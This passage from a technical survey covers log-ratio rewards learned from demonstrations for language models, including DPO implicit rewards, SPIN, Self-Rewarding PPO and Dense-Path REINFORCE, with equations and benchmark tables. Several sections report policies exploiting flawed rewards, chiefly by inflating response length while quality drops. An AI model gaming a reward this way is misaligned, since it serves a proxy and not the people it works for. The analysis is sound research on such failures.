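The best-of-N results fit this explanation, but they do not test it directly, because Sun and van der Schaar did not examine which features the classifiers used. GPT-4 both provided the demonstrations and judged the outputs, which may have inflated the wins over the fine-tuned model.

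The winning reward estimates log πS − log π0, the change made by fine-tuning, so it is not a residual reward. All its information about the demonstrators comes through the fine-tuned model. With the base model as reference and β = 1, its optimum is πS, so it could not improve on fine-tuning. With πS as the reference, the optimum is proportional to πS²/π0, which gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.78 in the example. Best-of-N selection from the fine-tuned model also moves in this direction. The experiment therefore favours extrapolating beyond the fine-tuned model over closing its remaining gap to the demonstrators.

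### Chosen features and a retrained classifier

PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, addresses the authorship problem differently. It keeps the demonstrations as positives but gives the classifier only the eight measured properties of each response: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from Gemma 3 27B, the proportions of five topics, and the length. The classifier is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products.

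Best-of-16 selection with this kind of reward had helped only modestly, but reinforcement learning gave larger gains. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GPT-5.1 demonstrations for adults and children. Each time they retrained the classifier, they gave equal weight to the initial data and to recent policy responses with matching demonstrations. They computed the KL penalty against the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates in percent against the original Qwen model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and ties excluded.

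| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| PARED from the original model | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 |

PARED on its own did better than fine-tuning with 500 demonstrations and worse with 4,000. Applied after fine-tuning, it helped in both cases.

Retraining the classifier made a large difference. In a comparison run starting from the fine-tuned model, Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it. The classifier had positive weights on length, and the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen classifier scored a random policy response above a random demonstration about 92% of the time. But length has little to do with quality, and the policy's win rate was 58.1%, well below the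 rate for fine-tuning alone.

With retraining, the average response length stayed near 648 tokens because long responses became common among the negatives and the classifier stopped rewarding them. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen and retrained classifiers gave similar win rates, 83.7% and 84.6%. Most of the benefit of retraining therefore came from controlling length, which was a badly chosen feature.

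It is less clear that PARED improved the fine-tuned model by making it a better imitator. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations. This distance fell by 69% when training started from the original Qwen model but increased when it started from the fine-tuned model, even though the latter run produced the highest win rate.

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are one possible source of the extra gain, because they reflect a larger model's judgment, which the demonstrations don't contain. But optimizing the average of the two scores directly, without a classifier, reduced the fine-tuned Qwen model's win rate to 73.8%. The demonstrations seem to have provided a better way to combine the scores than a plain average.

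That advantage did not hold for a second model, Gemma 3 4B. PARED raised the fine-tuned model's win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, while optimizing the two scores directly raised it to 75.9%. Wiliński and colleagues note that the judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

Features cannot help with a quality the classifier cannot recognize. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish human bug fixes from the current policy's fixes. They removed the policy's written reasoning, so the classifier received only the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix. When the classifier's output was the only reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but did not fix more bugs.

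An exact log-ratio would have penalized wrong fixes heavily, because the human fixes were correct and many of the model's were not. But the classifier had to infer correctness from the code, and Damani and colleagues conclude that edit size is much easier to learn.

### Learning from a policy's own errors

Another way to remove authorship from the comparison is to take both the positives and the negatives from the policy and separate them by some other criterion. Li and colleagues, whose caption rewards had learned about length and authorship, tried this with automatic checks. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. For captions, a program checked for objects not in the image, and for questions, it compared the answer with the known one. They then trained a small reward model on 3,462 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response to the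 same prompt.

Ideally, such a classifier learns the log-odds that a response is correct given the features available to it, plus a constant for each prompt. Style affects this score only if it helps predict which of the policy's responses are correct.

The table shows how often the selected caption mentioned a missing object, averaged over four combinations of caption set and model.

| Selection from 16 captions | Captions with a missing object |
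|---|---|
| Random | 39% |
| Reward trained on human captions versus model captions | 42% |
| Reward trained on human captions versus edited copies | 40% |
| Reward trained on the models' correct versus incorrect responses | 32% |
| Best possible selection | 8% |

Generating a single caption by always taking the most likely token gave 37%, so only the reward trained on the models' own errors did better than no selection. The improvement was 5.1 percentage points, and 4.1 points on captions that Li and colleagues had left out of training. The same program labelled the training pairs and measured the result, so the test covers missing objects, not the general accuracy of the captions.

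The automatic labels seem to matter more than the source of the text. Li and colleagues also trained a reward to score a model's captions above edited copies of them, which keeps the source the same but doesn't check the originals. This reward's selections were about as good as random ones. Rewards trained on edits ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not identify the most accurate of 16 unedited captions.

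The reward trained on the models' own errors was worse at judging text from other models. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between responses about images, was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the edit-trained reward it replaced. Selecting a reward by benchmark accuracy would therefore have favored the edit-trained one, even though it was no better than random selection at choosing captions.

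## Implicit log-ratio rewards in direct preference optimization and self-play

A trained language model defines a log-ratio reward without any classifier. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for that response to the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), used this reward to learn from preference labels without reinforcement learning. The reward's formula is almost the same as that of a log-ratio reward learned from demonstrations, but whether DPO leads to imitation depends on the data.

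### From the optimal policy back to its reward

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for text. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) drops out. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of π*. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

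−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Each training step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The size of the step is proportional to the probability of the wrong order under the implicit reward. This probability starts at one half for every pair, because the policy equals the reference model, and shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

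"Direct Preference Optimization" proves that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. The log-ratio form therefore doesn't restrict which responses can receive high reward. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, regardless of the data used to train it.

### What determines the numerator

In the demonstration method, the numerator of the log-ratio is pD, which describes what demonstrators write and is fixed before policy optimization starts. In DPO, the numerator is the policy itself, which doesn't describe what demonstrators write. Training adjusts it until the differences in implicit reward fit the preference labels. Both methods end with a policy equal to the numerator.

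Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. For a more extreme case, suppose that demonstrators answer a question correctly only 1% of the time and the base model does so 2% of the time. Labellers who check the facts choose the correct answer in 98 out of 100 comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 49 = 3.89. With β = 1 and the base model as reference, the results are:

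| | Misconception | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model π0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Demonstration distribution pD | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Log-ratio reward from demonstrations | 0.01 | −0.69 |
| Optimal policy for that reward | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| DPO policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Implicit reward of the DPO policy | −0.67 | 3.22 |

The two rewards rank the answers differently. The demonstration reward makes the correct answer less common than in the base model, while the labels make it 25 times as common. At β = 0.5, the DPO policy would be correct 98% of the time.

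The penalty coefficient β also works differently in the two methods. Preference labels fix the size of the reward differences, and β determines how far the policy moves in response, so the labels don't favor any particular value of β. With a log-ratio reward from demonstrations, only β = 1 reproduces the demonstration distribution pD.

This calculation assumes that labellers compare all possible responses. If they don't, the DPO loss can leave part of the policy undetermined. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The only label prefers the first response to the second. Reinforcement learning on a reward that fits this label produces a policy that always gives the first response. DPO can reach its lowest loss with any mixture of the first and third, because the loss depends only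 on the two labelled responses. A real language model gives every response some probability, but labels still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

### Demonstrations as the preferred responses

A trainer without preference labels can still use the DPO loss by treating each demonstration as the preferred response and a model's output as the rejected one. If the outputs come from a model π_neg, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward equals log pD − log π_neg, up to a constant for each prompt, just as for a Bradley–Terry classifier. The policy is then

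π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [pD(y)/π_neg(y)]^(1/β).

If the base model is both π_neg and π_ref, and β = 1, this is pD, the demonstration distribution, reached without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. These "preferences" record only who wrote each answer, so an expert's mistake counts as better than a model's correct answer. In the misconception example, the policy would therefore be correct 1% of the time.

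Choosing β requires more care here than with real preference labels. Swamy and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their DPO experiments on human preferences. When demonstrations are the preferred responses and base samples are the rejected ones, the same β corresponds to λ = 20, which pushes the policy far past the demonstrators.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, repeat this procedure in rounds. Their method, SPIN, starts from a fine-tuned model. In each round, the current model p_t generates answers to the prompts in the demonstration set. A new model is then trained with the DPO loss, using p_t as the reference, to prefer the demonstrations to these answers. The new model replaces p_t in the next round.

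Since p_t supplies both the negatives and the reference, they match. Chen and colleagues prove that the exact result of a round is

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) [pD(y)/p_t(y)]^(1/β),

where β is the coefficient they call λ. If p_t already equals pD, the ratio is 1 for every response and the model stays the same. The demonstration distribution is thus a fixed point for any β.

Whether SPIN reaches this fixed point is a separate matter. Chen and colleagues say that their update naturally converges to pD, but for text it is the same as NAIL's, which converges only for β above 0.5. Starting from the fine-tuned model in the three-response example, the exact updates are:

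| β | After one round (A, B, C) | After two rounds (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.30, 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.59 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.07, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

At β = 0.1, the policy goes from almost always answering C to almost always answering A. In practice, training stops long before it reaches the exact optimum of a round, so a small β doesn't necessarily cause such swings, but then the theorem no longer describes the trained model.

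Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on about 200,000 dialogues generated with OpenAI models, and reused 50,000 of the prompts. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Two more epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added no more than about one point. After two rounds, SPIN scored higher than the same starting model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4.

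Supervised fine-tuning and SPIN use the same demonstrations and have the same ideal endpoint, so SPIN's gain must come from generalization or optimization, which can include moving past pD. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human demonstrations limits how well the method can perform. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's synthetic answers, so half of the negatives came from an older model than the reference.

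Zeng and colleagues had less success with later rounds when they ran SPIN on another 7-billion-parameter model. They used MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers to two-turn questions out of 10. The score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round, then fell to 3.29 after two, possibly because of overshooting.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) traces the instability to the structure of the loss. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel for every policy, so the pair provides no gradient. Nearly identical answers give little guidance for a similar reason. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the demonstration becomes less likely, if the model's own answer loses probability faster. *SPACE* (2025) replaces this loss with a noise-contrastive one that treats real and synthetic responses separately.

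### The linear version and supervised fine-tuning

SPIN trains a model by comparing demonstrations with the model's own outputs. Swamy and colleagues show that in one version of SPIN, these outputs contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so the comparison gives the model no more to learn from, on average, than supervised fine-tuning does. This version uses a linear loss, the model output's log-ratio minus the demonstration's, and draws fresh outputs from the current policy at every step.

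The reference model does not change during a step, so it has no gradient. The expected gradient from the negatives is then

Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. Only the demonstration term remains, and its gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning. The theorem needs no assumption about which policies the model can represent. For a finite sample, the negatives add noise to the gradient but do not change its average.

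Chen and colleagues had rejected a linear loss because it has no lower bound, so training could push the log-probabilities of the model's old answers toward minus infinity. The two results are compatible because they concern different negatives. With one adjustable score per response, as in the earlier softmax example, the expected gradient for fresh negatives sampled from the current policy π is pD − π, which is zero when π = pD. If all the negatives come from p_t, the expected gradient is pD − p_t, which doesn't change as π changes. With the base model as p_t, training would keep raising C's score and lowering A's until the policy always answered C.

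SPIN's logistic loss prevents this by reducing the weight of pairs that the policy already separates well. At the start of each round, every pair has the same weight and the negatives come from the current policy, so the expected gradient is β/2 times the supervised gradient. SPIN and supervised fine-tuning therefore begin each round in the same direction, and differ only as the policy moves away from the model that generated the negatives.

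### Learning an explicit or an implicit reward

Li and colleagues (2024) derive a similar method from inverse reinforcement learning in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. They maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations, but allow only policies that are optimal for some reward with a KL penalty to a reference model. They argue that this restriction makes the policy less extreme than supervised fine-tuning does.

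In the example, the reference model gives three possible responses equally often, and the data contain a single demonstration of the third. Supervised fine-tuning produces a policy that always gives the third response. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the restricted policy gives it with probability e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), or 79% when R/β = 2. Without this limit, the best reward for the third response would grow indefinitely, and the policy would again approach giving that response every time.

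One of the two algorithms the paper tests, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), trains a separate reward model on demonstrations and policy samples, then optimizes the policy against it. One round was enough to beat supervised fine-tuning, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and 10,000 preferred responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as demonstrations. The same public reward model was used to select high-scoring demonstrations and to grade the policies, which may have favoured a method that optimizes a score.

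In a related test, the models never trained on the rejected responses in the dataset. The supervised model still gave these responses higher probability than the preferred ones, but both reward-learning algorithms reversed the order.

The other algorithm, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), uses the log-ratio of the policy to its reference in place of a reward model. SPIN is the special case of IRFT in which the policy generates negatives only once per round of training. Li, Li and colleagues varied how often the policy generated new negatives. The table shows average scores on the six benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, and the 7-billion-parameter model is the one they started from.

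| Training | Sets of negatives | 1.4B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| 2 epochs | 1 (SPIN) | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 2 epochs | 5 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 2 epochs | 8 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 4 epochs | 2 (SPIN) | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| 4 epochs | 10 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 4 epochs | 16 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

More frequent sampling helped the small model slightly but gave the large one no consistent benefit. Two rounds of SPIN improved the large model by 1.54 points, compared with 3.98 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

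Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with a method that alternates between training a separate reward model on demonstrations and optimizing the policy. After one round, the alternating method scored 6.33 on MT-Bench, slightly above SPIN's 6.16. After two rounds it reached 6.60, while SPIN had collapsed. The separate reward model also ranked responses more accurately than SPIN's implicit reward on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs, but it requires more memory and additional sampling.

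### Why implicit rewards often rank new responses worse

A similar gap appears when both kinds of reward learn from preference labels. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that DPO's implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as a separate reward model. In five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

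Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit reward was a linear function of the model's internal representation of the prompt and complete response. The implicit reward was β times the log-ratio to the starting model.

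An experiment by Razin and colleagues counts against one possible explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because the same network must both judge and generate responses. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it generated no correct routes. This is possible because a log-ratio can be high for a response that remains very unlikely. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, its log-ratio is 2.3, but the model will still almost never produce it.

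Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens. Suppose a model with frozen internal representations learns to prefer "Yes" to "No" as a one-token answer. Training changes only the output weights for these two tokens, because the difference between their log-probabilities is the difference between their logits. "Sure" and "Nope" keep their logits, and their probabilities change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards remain equal. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if the model represents "Sure" similarly to "Yes" and "Nope" similarly to "No". Razin and colleagues prove this result for one-token responses, where the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training.

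On longer responses, the implicit reward's accuracy can fall below chance. Token probabilities at each position sum to one, so making one wording more likely can lower the reward of another wording with the same meaning. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, marked as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

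Larger tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained three times on either general chat preferences (UltraFeedback) or mathematics preferences (RewardMATH). The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
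| Mathematics | New mathematics examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward was better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, but the implicit reward did as well or better when the subject changed. Further tests ruled out two other explanations, that the implicit reward does worse because it uses the representations of unfinished responses or because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

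Zeng and colleagues also found a large gap after training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Their explicit reward scored 71.2% on RewardBench, and DPO's implicit reward scored 51.2%. The explicit reward also led on reasoning (69.2% versus 47.3%), which covers mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues had found the implicit reward ahead in those subjects. They tested more models and repeated their runs, but the disagreement makes it hard to predict which kind of reward will transfer better to a new subject.

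The exact log-ratio includes the demonstrators' style, so a reward learned from demonstrations can be sensitive to wording without being wrong. The error is in how the model generalizes to phrases missing from the demonstrations. An implicit reward, computed by subtracting one language model's log-probabilities from another's, may have this weakness. A classifier with a linear output can instead apply a learned judgment to new wording, though it may also apply a learned preference for length or authorship.

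## Experiments that reward a model with its own fine-tuning ratio

A trainer who has already fine-tuned a model can get a log-ratio reward without a classifier. The fine-tuned model πS is an estimate of the demonstration distribution, and anyone with the weights of πS and π0 can compute

log πS(y|x) − log π0(y|x)

for any response. Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier to estimate this same quantity. Computing it directly avoids the classifier's errors, but the ratio still describes πS and not the demonstrators.

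With the base model as reference and β = 1, the optimal policy for this reward is πS, so a run that starts from πS is already at the optimum. The reward and the penalty are equal for every response it samples, so no sample changes the policy. The closest experiment is the on-policy distillation of Yang and colleagues at λ = 1, which brought the student to about its teacher's level.

Two groups have nevertheless reported gains from starting at πS and training on a reward of this kind. Neither used equal weights.

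### A cloned policy as its own reward

The idea comes from control research. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, asked for which reward a behaviour-cloned policy is already optimal. The answer has the same form as DPO's implicit reward:

r(s, a) = α log[q(a|s)/p(a|s)],

where q is the cloned policy, p is a prior that treats all actions alike, and α is the penalty coefficient. Their method, CSIL, clones the expert, computes this reward, and then trains the clone further in its environment.

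If the further training also used α as its coefficient, the clone would stay optimal. Watson and colleagues therefore lower the coefficient, which they note is necessary to improve on the clone. They add that no reinforcement learning is needed if the demonstrations cover enough of the environment.

A lower coefficient on the KL penalty helps a robot learn to return to the states that the expert demonstrated. In states that the expert never visited, the clone should fall back on the prior, which makes the ratio 1 and the reward zero. In demonstrated states, the clone's actions usually earn a positive reward. If the reward and the penalty have equal weights, the penalty cancels this reward and every state has a soft value of zero. A lower coefficient makes the demonstrated states more valuable than the others.

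Watson and colleagues tested this in a small simulated environment with one start, one goal and one forbidden state. Cloning matched the expert's return of 1.237 under the original conditions. When a random disturbance pushed the agents off course, cloning's return fell to 0.002, compared with 0.044 for CSIL and 0.052 for the expert. CSIL also solved complex control tasks from a single demonstration, where cloning alone was ineffective. But CSIL seemed to fail when cloning failed even with many demonstrations.

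Little of this advantage carries over to text, where nothing pushes the model off course. The reward is also less reliable away from the demonstrations. Watson and colleagues had to design a network that returns to the prior outside its training data, because ordinary neural networks behave arbitrarily there. A fine-tuned language model has no similar mechanism to return it to π0 on an unfamiliar prompt.

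In CSIL, penalizing distance from the uniform prior made the policies diverge, so Watson and colleagues penalized distance from the cloned policy instead, but kept the uniform prior in the reward. This mismatch matters for the language experiments because, for a single decision, it makes the optimal policy further from the prior than the clone is, whatever the penalty coefficient.

### Self-Rewarding PPO

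In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied CSIL's reward to language models. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 demonstrations from 11 sources. Starting from πS, they then trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. This stage used prompts from UltraFeedback, without its responses or preference labels. The reward was log πS − log π0 for the whole response, given at its last token.

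The table shows results for Mistral-7B in percent. IFEval tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, GSM8K contains school math problems, GPQA contains graduate-level questions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the responses over a fixed set of alternatives. Each figure is the mean of two scores for the task, except for GSM8K.

| Training | IFEval | GSM8K | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Average |
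|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 37.3 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 21.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 41.5 | 46.5 | 25.1 | 6.8 | 29.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 6 epochs | 37.4 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 7.4 | 24.22 |
| Fine-tuning, then one round of SPIN | 41.9 | 43.0 | 23.2 | 5.1 | 28.29 |
| Fine-tuning, then Self-Rewarding PPO | 44.5 | 46.9 | 25.4 | 12.9 | 32.43 |

About 60% of the 2.47-point gain over fine-tuning comes from AlpacaEval and most of the rest from IFEval. Scores on mathematics and graduate-level questions hardly changed. On Llama-3-8B, one IFEval score rose from 28.4 to 41.5, but accuracy on GPQA with written reasoning fell from 25.7 to 18.3.

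Zhang and colleagues also tried adding 9,000 GPT-4 responses to UltraFeedback prompts to the fine-tuning data. Mistral scored 35.2 on GSM8K after this extra fine-tuning, and PPO brought it back up to 41.4. Llama rose from 47.3 to 53.2 in the same setup. A reward taken from πS could repair damage already present in πS because the ratio compares πS with the original base model, so it also contains whatever πS had kept from Tulu's mathematical demonstrations.

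### What the PPO stage was aiming at

Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.2 or 0.5 and do not name the reference model for the KL penalty. The two natural candidates are π0 and πS. With π0, the optimum is the extrapolated policy πS^λ π0^(1−λ) with λ = 1/β. With πS, the step from π0 to πS counts once more, so λ = 1 + 1/β. For the three-response example, the targets are:

| Reference | β | λ | A | B | C |
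|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Base | 0.5 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Base | 0.2 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.2 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only the first row has πS as its target, and Zhang and colleagues did not run that setting. All the settings they could have used have targets past πS. Their gains are therefore evidence about extrapolation, like Sun and van der Schaar's best-of-N results with the same ratio, and don't contradict the prediction for equal weights.

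The missing detail, which reference the penalty uses, matters less than it seems because both references push the policy in the same direction at the start. At πS, a response's reward minus its penalty is (1 − β) log[πS/π0] with the base reference and log[πS/π0] with the fine-tuned one. With the base reference, the push is half as strong at β = 0.5 and disappears only at β = 1.

The run probably ended long before it reached any of these targets. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 1/200 of the rate used to fine-tune Llama, and training lasted two or three passes over the prompts. Such a run would stop a little past πS, which would explain why a nominal λ of 2 to 6 did no obvious harm, even though Yang and colleagues found that training could already become unstable at 1.5.

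### Other explanations for the gain

In the first experiment, the PPO models trained on UltraFeedback prompts and the fine-tuned models did not. New prompts add no information about how the demonstrators would answer them, but they do affect how the policy changes. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama by PPO with a public reward model trained on preference labels, the IFEval score rose only from 28.4 to 31.1, compared with 41.5 for the log-ratio reward. Assuming both runs used the same prompts, the prompts alone cannot account for the log-ratio run's gain. The comparison is inexact because the log-ratio run lasted three passes and the other lasted two.

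Longer fine-tuning is a weak baseline. Six epochs on Tulu made Mistral worse mainly because its mathematics score collapsed, which looks like overfitting. A better baseline would combine the logits of πS and π0 at each token with a λ slightly above 1, as in decoding-time realignment. If this matched PPO's gain without further training, extrapolation would be enough to explain the result. Any additional gain from PPO would come from its sampling and updates.

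### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, removed the new prompts. They drew 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public set of model-written answers, and used the same prompts for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their reward also has a different denominator. Instead of π0 it uses a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning, here called π_half:

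r(s, a) = log πS(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

The reward is high for tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning. Each token gets credit for its own reward and those of all later tokens, with no discount. The updates use REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that doesn't need a critic network to predict future reward.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model to the fine-tuned one on three sets of prompts, as a percentage that counts each tie as half a win. The last two columns give MT-Bench scores out of 10.

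| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, fine-tuned | MT-Bench, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 5.74 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 6.83 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 5.23 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 5.32 | 5.54 |

SPIN, trained on the same demonstrations, won 51.4% to 58.7% of comparisons with the fine-tuned models. The new method beat SPIN on every measure, so this type of reward can produce a gain without new prompts.

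The KL weight in these runs was 0.00001. If the penalty used πS as its reference, λ along the line from π_half to πS would be about 100,000, and the optimal policy would always give the response with the largest ratio. The trained policy here also depends on when training stopped.

### Does fine-tuning learn a reward?

Li and colleagues justify their method with a different argument, that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward for every token. They start from inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), a method for inferring an expert's reward. Let Q(s, a) be the model's logit for token a after prefix s, and let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens. Then log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). IQ-Learn takes the reward for a token to be Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the prefix after adding the token, and maximizes

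Σ_t [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0)

averaged over the demonstrations. A finished response has a value of zero, so regrouping the terms gives

Σ_t [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] = Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t).

This is the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximizes. The algebra is correct, but the fine-tuned model is already optimal for the resulting reward, which supports the prediction that there is nothing left to gain. In IQ-Learn, the policy maximizes the inferred reward plus its own entropy, weighted equally. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the inferred reward is log πS. The average of log πS under π plus the entropy of π is −KL(π||πS), so the fine-tuned model πS already maximizes this objective. Improving on it requires a different objective, which Li and colleagues create by leaving out the entropy term, subtracting log π_half and making the penalty almost zero.

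*Beyond Imitation* contains two further proofs, but neither closes this gap. The first bounds the error in the learned reward by the error in the policy, but it assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, while the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no such penalty. The second guarantees that the true reward also improves if the learned reward rises by more than 2H times the largest error for any token, where H is the maximum number of tokens. With the paper's limit of 1,024 tokens, the learned reward would have to rise by more than 2,048 times that error.

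The likelihood also doesn't determine V, because adding the same number to every logit after a prefix changes V but not the probabilities. This may be why adding the value terms back into the reward lowered the win rate on all twelve combinations of model and prompt set, by 2 to 9 points.

The reward can locate a mistake, which is a better argument for using it. Li and colleagues took a correct calculation of overtime pay and changed one factor from 1.2 to 2.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens. A trainer could use this signal to assign credit, but this is a single example, and πS already contains the same information.

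### What the ablations support

The best checkpoint for the denominator was near the middle of fine-tuning for all four models. Li and colleagues suggest that an earlier checkpoint makes the rewards large and noisy, while a later one is so close to πS that little signal remains. Extrapolation leads to a similar prediction, because a step from π0 would include the whole change from web text to assistant-style answers, and a step from a late checkpoint would be mostly noise.

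Li and colleagues also tried giving the full reward at the end of the response, as Zhang and colleagues had done. This did worse on every benchmark for all four models, though sometimes by less than a point, and for Mistral the win rates fell below 50%. They attribute the difference to better credit assignment with per-token rewards. The two versions have the same optimum. Without discounting, they also have the same expected gradient, because the returns used to update each token differ only by the rewards of earlier tokens, which that token cannot affect. Rewarding each token separately reduces the noise in each update, which is an advantage in a short run.

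### Why responses grow longer

Zhang and colleagues had also tried giving their reward token by token, but responses kept getting longer while their quality fell. They noticed that almost every generated token had a non-negative reward and that the token ending the response received no distinctive reward.

The positive rewards follow from the definition. If πS generates the text, the average reward for the next token is

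Σ_a πS(a|s) log[πS(a|s)/π0(a|s)] = KL(πS(·|s)||π0(·|s)),

which cannot be negative. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a response of 200 tokens earns 20 and one of 400 tokens earns 40, whether or not the second half is useful. With the base model as reference and β = 1, πS also pays a penalty of 0.1 per token, so extra length earns nothing. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.02 and each extra token still earns 0.08. With πS as the reference, the starting policy pays no penalty and keeps the full 0.1.

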